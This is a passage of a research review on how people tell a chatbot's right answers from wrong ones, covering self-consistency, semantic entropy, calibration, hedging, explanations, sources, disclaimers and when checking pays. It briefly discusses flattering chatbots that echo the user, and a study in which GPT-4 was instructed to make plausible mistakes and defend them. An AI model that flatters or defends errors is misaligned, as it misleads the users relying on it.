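Swoopes and colleagues, whose logic puzzle about Keira, Clarissa and Olive appeared earlier, tested the effect of more variation on 19 people, nearly all students. Each person worked on one of four questions and saw, in an order that varied between participants, a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour.

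Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the system seemed showed no statistically significant effect of the display. With only 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The questionnaires also did not measure whether people got better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

In interviews, several participants took agreement among the model's answers as a sign of reliability. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. Another thought the consistency meant that the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database. Both had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and the answers were correct, but the same reasoning would have led them to accept a wrong answer just as readily if the model had kept repeating it.

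People interpreted disagreement in different ways. A participant who saw conflicting solutions to the logic puzzle concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked about the inventor of the lightbulb, thought the differing answers showed that the model could find lesser-known facts and was "really knowledgeable", but said that frequent disagreement on a rare topic would lower their trust. Answers that include different facts are perhaps a fair sign of broad knowledge, but users first have to notice that the facts don't contradict one another.

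The puzzle also shows that it matters how a user responds to disagreement. Of the ten answers, five named Keira, four named Clarissa and one named nobody. A user who chose the most common answer would have been wrong, but one who took the disagreement as a reason to work through the puzzle would probably have found the right answer.

### Larger experiments with several suggestions

A larger experiment gave people advice from several different models instead of repeated answers from one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. Participants answered first, then saw predictions from one, three or five simple statistical models, along with explanations written by GPT-4o. Each model was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

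In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five gave no further benefit. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right more often than a majority of three, so either the extra advisers repeated the same errors or people didn't make good use of them. Strong agreement encouraged over-reliance, a single dissenter made people less inclined to follow the majority, and wide disagreement confused them. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately picked models that often disagreed, so agreement was probably better evidence that an answer was right than it would be among repeated answers from one language model.

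A second suggestion can also help people without helping them catch errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point improvement on those it got wrong was not statistically significant. The comparison was with people who had no AI help, so it can't show whether two answers worked better than one.

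### How software uses agreement

Developers use the same signal automatically in self-consistency, where a program samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting can lower accuracy on hard problems. If a model gets a two-option question right 40% of the time, the majority answer from three samples is right 35% of the time, and the majority answer from 25 samples is right only about 15% of the time.

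Counting votes is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. For sentences, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, which measures how far the answers differ in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the method, a program samples $K$ answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then treats each group's share of the answers as a probability $p_k$ and computes

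$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. For the puzzle's split of five, four and one, it is about 0.94, using natural logarithms. If no two answers agree, it is 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. A developer can set a threshold above which the product warns the user or declines to answer.

The grouping can treat compatible answers as conflicting. A statement that Richard Feynman was born in Queens implies that he was born in New York City, but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict version of the method would put these two correct statements in separate groups. A more serious problem is that the method, like a human reader, can't detect an error that repeats in every answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five wrong answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, so the method rates them as reliable.

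Stable errors are common enough to matter. In the models tested for *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), between 10% and 40% of false answers passed the threshold for certainty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 at a time. On the science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Keeping only the high-agreement cases raised accuracy only from 48% to 52%.

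Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when the model wrote out its reasoning, raising accuracy from 58% to 72%. Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the questions, since reordering the four options changed the full-size model's majority answer on 44% of 48 sampled questions. Ding warns that some of the answer keys may be wrong. The questions were also chosen to be difficult, so agreement on an ordinary factual question is probably much better evidence.

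As models improve, repeated sampling may catch fewer errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave a 77-question law school admission test to eight models, five times each. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions, compared with 22% and 38% for the two small models. The paper concludes that the stronger models' few errors recurred in all five samples. This is slightly overstated, since voting across the samples corrected two of Claude Opus 4's five mistakes, though it corrected none for GPT-5.

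Voting also has limited value when a model carries out a long task. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites work by Mehta in which voting raised the accuracy of multi-step agents by at most two points, because the agents had already committed to their early errors. Differences between an agent's runs still helped identify which results not to trust.

### Asking a different model

A user who suspects that a model keeps making the same error might ask a different company's model. This is a better test than asking the same model again, but models share many of their mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one large set of test results and 60% on another, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Both rates were about double the baseline or higher, and more accurate models had more errors in common.

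*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Within one model, the random parts of the errors in different samples were almost uncorrelated, so averaging the samples would cancel them. But different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values, so averaging across models would leave much of that shared error in place.

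*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Reading time, lost trust and variation that isn't error

Comparing answers takes time. The Nobel passages were up to 180 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading one that long takes 45 seconds and reading ten takes seven and a half minutes, which may be longer than looking the fact up. Lee and colleagues discuss this burden but did not measure it. Swoopes and colleagues gave participants at most four minutes for ten unhighlighted answers and found no significant rise in reported workload, but they suspect that participants did not read closely enough to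 feel the extra work. Software can compare the answers and show only the conflicts, but generating the extra answers still costs money.

Users may also lose trust in a system that is usually right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one participant trusted ChatGPT less after it answered simple questions inconsistently. This loss of trust becomes under-reliance if the person also stops using the system for tasks it does well.

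For writing and advice, different answers may all be good. Ten drafts of a wedding speech could have very high semantic entropy without containing a mistake, and a writer may want several to choose from. The four participants who asked Swoopes and colleagues' question about work-life balance welcomed variation more than those who asked factual questions, although one complained that the suggestions conflicted.

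Another of the four said that seeing more responses increased their trust, because they could always find something they approved of. This is harmless when choosing a speech, but with a factual question it lets people pick the answer they already believed. One reader of the Nobel passages did this after noticing that one of the two matched their first guess.

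## Do stated confidence, explanations, sources and tone help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Stated confidence and links to sources can help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones if the confidence tracks the model's accuracy and the sources are sound. Explanations mostly make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, though they may help more on problems where readers can check the reasoning themselves. Warnings on every answer tend to make people more cautious, and friendly wording makes them slightly less cautious.

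Stated confidence, explanations, sources and tone all come with a single reply, unlike the repeated answers in the previous section. As before, a cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between how often they accept the right ones and how often they accept the wrong ones.

### What the model computes and what the user reads

On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities a model computes for the letters A to D give a measure of its confidence, but a chat reply doesn't show them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of people who saw only the model's prose.

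They gave 350 exam questions each to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. The trivia questions had no lettered options, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

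The researchers scored both sets of estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

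Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates of the models' accuracy were further off than the models' own confidence. On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates that overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to span the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot to perform as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The question choice can't explain the discrimination gap, because AUC depends only on how people rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at ranking the answers.

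In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had reworded to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. People's estimates closely followed how sure the wording sounded, and also rose with length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave no reasons. But people's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, so the extra text made answers more believable but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

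### Matching the words to the confidence

Since people respond to wording, a developer could have the model sound unsure when its computed confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing data by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps were much smaller in those cases.

Each question in the experiment appeared about equally often with each kind of wording, and the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence afterwards. UC Irvine's account of the research (2025) incorrectly describes the two as linked during the experiment. People who used a system with matched wording throughout might respond more strongly, because they could learn that uncertain wording reflected lower confidence.

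Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their judgments about the model, but not the accuracy of their own answers. They seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Overall, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right in 39% of those cases.

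A warning that an answer is doubtful may not help a user who knows nothing about the subject and has to choose an answer anyway. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options. If the user picks one of the other three instead, they have a 20% chance of being right, so accepting the model's answer is still better. The warning becomes useful if the user can look the answer up, ask somebody else or leave the question blank, and most people outside an experiment can do at least one of these.

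Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model's prose would sound more confident than its own probabilities warrant. The first is that developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so the training may favour explanations that are too convincing. The second is that models generate text one token at a time, so once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. These experiments don't directly support either hypothesis.

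### Why a confidence figure has to be calibrated

A confidence figure is calibrated if answers labelled 90% are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. A calibrated figure can still be useless. Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, but state their confidence differently. (The AUC figures count ties as half.)

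| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right | 0 | 0.79 |
| C | 99% where model B states 90%, and 90% where B states 40% | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| D | 90% on 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 28 are right | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figure doesn't help users find the wrong answers. With Model B, a user who checks the 40 answers marked 40% will catch 24 of the 30 errors, compared with about 12 from checking 40 answers at random.

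Model C ranks its answers just as well as model B, but anyone who takes its figures literally will accept everything, including 24 wrong answers marked 90%. A user could learn that this model's "90%" means 40%, but that would take feedback, which chatbot users often don't get, as an earlier section explained. Model D's figures differ from answer to answer but don't help users find errors. Looking up its 40 answers marked 40% will catch 12 errors, about as many as looking up any 40 at random. A confidence figure therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones and, if people take it at face value, also be calibrated.

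In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that stated its confidence. Well-calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval: 18% to 23%). Miscalibrated scores raised it by 2%, with an interval that included zero. People tended to follow the AI when it was wrong but stated high confidence, and to stick with their own judgment when it was right but stated low confidence.

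Participants also found the AI more useful when its confidence was high and when it was well calibrated. A company that chose its chatbot's wording by customer satisfaction alone could therefore make it sound too sure.

The 20% gain is much better than what Steyvers and colleagues found, perhaps because people who have a reason to doubt the AI's answer can work out a logic puzzle themselves, but not an unfamiliar fact.

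Whether a model is calibrated depends on the questions. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on exam questions, and GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. All three models are now old, but newer ones may still have the problem. In Ding's analysis of GPT-4.1, described in the previous section, close agreement among the model's answers to hard science questions was hardly any sign that they were right, so agreement would have been a very misleading confidence score. Developers who show users a confidence figure need to test it on the kinds of questions those users ask, and retest it after each update.

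### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots express doubt in words more often than in numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of wording doubt with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing but attributed to a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet. The AI answered four of the questions correctly.

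One group saw only plain answers. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8%, a statistically significant improvement. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%. They nearly always searched the internet, while people with the AI searched much less often and saw AI answers that were wrong half the time.

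The researchers also compared hedged and plain answers within each group, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so their figures can be restated as how often people accepted the AI's answer.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
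| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers, but lowered acceptance of wrong ones more. The analysis was exploratory and the estimates are uncertain, so the small improvements in telling right answers from wrong ones might not be real. If they are, they probably came from people doing their own research when a hedge made them doubt an answer, because the hedges were placed at random and couldn't show which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones.

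Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, which is true when each group is compared with the people who saw only plain answers. Within the groups, however, the impersonal hedge changed agreement with the AI more, by about 14 points compared with 6 for the first-person hedge. This may be because first-person hedges also made people more cautious about the AI's plain answers. People who saw first-person hedges also said they were less willing to use the system in future.

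Random hedging helped in this experiment partly because the AI was so often wrong. In the first-person group, hedging led people to accept 8.4 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and 3.0 fewer of every 100 right ones. At those rates, hedging every answer would prevent as many wrong acceptances as right ones if the AI were right about 74% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would accept about 2.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only 0.8 fewer wrong ones. A mostly accurate model should therefore hedge only the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

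### The same words from a different chatbot

Even a well-chosen phrase doesn't have a fixed effect. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. Each of three experiments had 50 participants.

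In one study, people played with an AI that usually sounded very certain and another that usually sounded unsure. Both also made identical, moderately confident statements, such as "I believe it's". People relied on these significantly less when they came from the AI that usually sounded certain, presumably because they compared each statement with how confident that AI usually sounded.

People also relied on the AI about 10% more for questions involving calculation than for other questions, though it expressed the same confidence in both. They may have assumed that a computer program must be good at arithmetic, which is often untrue of language models.

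These results complicate the plan to match a model's words to its confidence. A developer could work out that "I believe" should stand for 70%, then find that users read it differently once the model became more assertive in its other answers. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should measure what users do with a model's statements, because users can rely very differently on two models with the same measured calibration. Their game can't show whether context affects how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, since participants never saw the answers. It probably also exaggerates the effect of wording, because participants had little other information.

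### Explanations make wrong answers convincing too

When a chatbot answers a factual question, it usually adds supporting details, which could in principle help people spot a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was right on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

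The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. They took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them genuine, relevant and generally accurate.

| Share who agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
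| Difference | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |

The difference in the first column is negative because the researchers chose questions that people usually get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers don't report a significant difference between the increases.

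When responses had no sources, participants rated how well each one justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones 5.51. People were evidently judging whether the response gave reasons, with little idea whether those reasons were good. Explanations also made participants more confident in their own final answers, including the wrong ones.

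### What sources and contradictions add

Sources, by contrast, helped people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. Compared with bare answers, they raised agreement by about 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 when Theta was wrong. The improvement was statistically reliable. It was smaller when the response also included an explanation, because adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7.

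Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to open sources, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who does.

The benefit also depends on good sources. Several participants said they found an answer more credible just because it had links. If the links had been irrelevant or invented, as chatbots' citations sometimes are, people who didn't open them would presumably have believed the answers just as readily.

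Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

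A contradiction in the explanation helped, but seven in ten people still accepted the wrong answer. The contradictions occurred naturally on particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. None of the right answers came with an inconsistent explanation. If they had, people might have rejected those too, for example by losing trust in a long, correct reply because of one careless figure.

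### Explanations that readers can check

Some explanations do seem to help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of support on two sorts of problem: finding the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes, and answering logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test), which give all the necessary information in a short passage.

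In one study of the shape puzzles, 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence barely changed. The explanation then made them more confident without making them more accurate (48.8%).

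The LSAT study produced the opposite result. It gave 80 people ten questions each and fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. ChatGPT-5 generated the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations. Human experts had written the other set for an earlier study.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
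| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The group that received them was also the only one to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. The improvement in overall accuracy was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

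The most likely reason for the difference is that LSAT readers could check each step of the argument against the passage, so an attentive reader might notice when an explanation relied on a claim the passage didn't make. Readers of Theta's factual explanations had nothing to check them against and could only catch the occasional contradiction. With the shape puzzles, readers had to turn a description back into a visual pattern before they could test it.

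In a further study of the shape puzzles with 100 people, those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while those who read a written explanation corrected 16.2%. Probabilities might therefore work better than written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups had different AIs that could have made different mistakes.

The LSAT result also conflicts with a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations didn't improve people's scores on questions from the same test. Models write better explanations now, which may account for the difference, but a more fluent model could also write better arguments for wrong answers.

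### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Designers can also try to make readers more careful, rather than make answers more informative. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The advice included an explanation, and the researchers controlled how often the advice was good.

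One group saw a disclaimer under every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information". Another saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A third group got the reasoning without the answer, so for the jars they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

| | LSAT: switched to right advice | LSAT: switched to wrong advice | Difference |
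|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer, the highlighting and leaving out the answer each lowered the rate at which people switched to wrong LSAT advice. People also switched to right advice less often with the last two, but those decreases were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the balance between the two rates.

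This result does not show that disclaimers solve the problem. It came from two questions and was only just significant ($p = 0.04$) in an experiment that tested several interventions in several ways. None of the three interventions significantly improved people's final accuracy. The disclaimer also made no reliable difference to the balance between following helpful and unhelpful advice on the jars. With the disclaimer, people moved more than halfway towards helpful advice 74% of the time and towards unhelpful advice 53% of the time, compared with 80% and 61% without it.

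The disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it could help only by making people think harder, like the random hedges in the medical experiment. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as users learn to ignore the disclaimer. Most regular chatbot users have already seen such a warning many times.

Leaving the answer out of the advice worked badly for the jars. People moved more than halfway towards the advice about 45% of the time, whether it was helpful or unhelpful. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got the answer directly. Many seem to have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort.

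Highlighting has a different flaw, because the colours mark uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A low token probability may mean that the model could have phrased the same point in several ways, and a false name or date can have a high probability. The researchers had not told participants how they chose the highlighted words. Highlighting made people less confident, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did. On the LSAT questions, however, their confidence in their answers rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly.

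### Greetings, warmth and flattery

A chatbot's tone usually doesn't indicate whether its answer is right, so it can do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It could still affect how much people rely on the answer. In another of their trivia experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared two AIs that gave identical replies, except that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!"

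Greetings raised people's ratings of the AI's warmth by 33% on average and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.68%. The most effective greeting, "I'm happy to help!", raised reliance by 2.87%. These increases in reliance were statistically significant but much smaller than the effects of explanations or stated confidence.

The research also reports a much larger difference in reliance, 30%, between people who saw the greeting AI as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the greeting. Participants rated the AI after playing, so relying on it more may have led them to rate it higher. People who already thought well of such systems might also have both relied on it more and rated it higher.

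A single polite phrase is a weak test of tone. The trivia players had no relationship with their chatbot, and one that is warm throughout months of conversation might have a larger effect. Flattery could also do harm that warmth alone would not, because a flattering chatbot may change its answer to suit the user.

Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and asks a model that is right on 80%, with their errors independent. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

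$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 86\%$$

If the model always agrees with the user, its agreement leaves the chance that the user is right at 60%. If it echoes the user half of the time and answers independently the other half, agreement raises the chance to only 69%. The user can't tell an echo from independent agreement, and will probably feel more confident either way.

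Noticing flattery may not be enough to protect people from it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues described earlier, people found the chatbot more sycophantic than a human adviser but still trusted it more, though this did not affect how much they gave. A user who wants an independent opinion can at least ask without revealing which answer they favour.

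## When do people check an output, and when is checking worth the effort?

Checking an output is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, outweighs the effort it takes. People seem to follow this rule roughly, since they say they check what matters to them and accept everyday answers without checking. But many judge the risk of error by whether an answer looks wrong, and some of their checks, such as asking the model if it is sure, are unlikely to find a mistake.

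### What a check is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that an output contains an error and $d$ the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. Let $L$ be the extra loss if the error goes unnoticed instead of being fixed now, and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If 5% of outputs contain an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes two hours, then a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes. That makes it worthwhile for someone who can check in three minutes but not for someone who needs ten. If a missed error wastes ten hours, a check saves an average of 24 minutes and is worthwhile for both.

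Not checking can therefore be calibrated behaviour. If each accepted error wastes two hours, the slower person would spend 1,000 minutes checking 100 outputs to avoid losing 480. If she skips the checks, she will accept about five wrong outputs but lose less time overall.

A check is also worthless if its result wouldn't change what the person does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of the scenarios. The models ran 108 unnecessary tests, and 61 of those would have brought no benefit even if free.

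People can usually choose how thoroughly to check. Suppose the error rate is 5%, a quick read takes one minute and finds 40% of errors, and a thorough check takes ten minutes and finds 90%.

| Loss from an unnoticed error | Value of the quick read | Value of the thorough check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | Quick read |
| 5 hours | 6 minutes | 13.5 minutes | Quick read |
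| 10 hours | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Thorough check |

With a five-hour loss, the thorough check saves more than the ten minutes it takes. But the quick read is still the better choice, because the thorough check takes nine minutes longer and prevents only 7.5 minutes of additional loss. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same rule for chains of AI agents, where each level of checking is worth adopting over the one below only if the extra loss it prevents outweighs the extra effort.

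Users have to guess most of these numbers. The error rate varies by task, people don't know how many errors they miss, and the loss depends on what happens to the output later. A user who thinks the error rate is 0.5% when it is 5% will value the check in the first example at 29 seconds instead of 4.8 minutes. Checking against an independent source also improves the user's estimate of the error rate, so someone new to a model has a reason to check more than the formula alone would justify.

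When a model improves, more errors can go unnoticed because people stop checking its outputs. Suppose an accountant's check takes four minutes and finds 80% of errors, and she loses two hours to each error she misses. If 5% of outputs contain an error, checking saves her an average of 4.8 minutes per output, so she checks, and one output in 100 still contains an error she misses. If the model improves and the error rate falls to 4%, checking would save her only 3.8 minutes, less than the check takes, so she stops, and four outputs in 100 contain an unnoticed error.

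She is still slightly better off, because she now loses an average of 4.8 minutes per output to checks and missed errors, down from 5.2. But her clients get four times as many errors. If each error takes up eight hours of their time as well as two of hers, the check is worth about 19 minutes, and she should have kept checking. The rule gives the right answer for everyone only if the loss includes harm to other people.

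### What people say they check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% checked selectively and 11% never checked. A quarter described deciding whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. For example, they would check material for a university essay, but not simple facts or general knowledge.

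One participant said they were more likely to check an output when a mistake would do more damage, when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical.

Others said they checked only if an answer seemed wrong or unclear. A language model's errors often read just like its right answers, so people with this habit will catch some absurd mistakes and accept most of the plausible ones. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and a few participants lost trust after seeing it, including one who had already used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts.

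The survey probably overstates how much people check, because some participants who said they always verified outputs also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

### What conversation logs show

Records of real conversations don't depend on self-reports, though they miss any checking done elsewhere. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for these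 two kinds of reply.

The 28.7% measures scrutiny that shows up in people's replies, which differs from the share of answers they checked. Someone who confirmed an answer on another website and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted it. Typing "Are you sure?" counts as scrutiny, even though the person is only asking the system that may have made the mistake. The data also leave out every answer that ended a conversation.

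Users concentrated their scrutiny in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. This group made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. This fits the checking rule, because a failed technical fix is usually obvious and a draft often has no single right version. But Biswas and Lin did not adjust the comparison for other differences between the conversations.

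Asking the model about its own answer can leave a user more convinced of an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible mistakes and defend them. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

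In the survival task, one group of nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to pause, question it about a doubtful answer and then accept what it had said. One participant explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that it "convinced me". Questioning a chatbot this way is very unlikely to reveal an error if the chatbot always defends its answer. Ordinary chatbots sometimes change their answer when questioned, but they may do so even when the original answer was right.

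Liu and colleagues found four other behaviours that were related to how many of the planted errors people kept:

- When planning the trip, people who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People who kept fewer errors spent time reading the task before turning to the chatbot.
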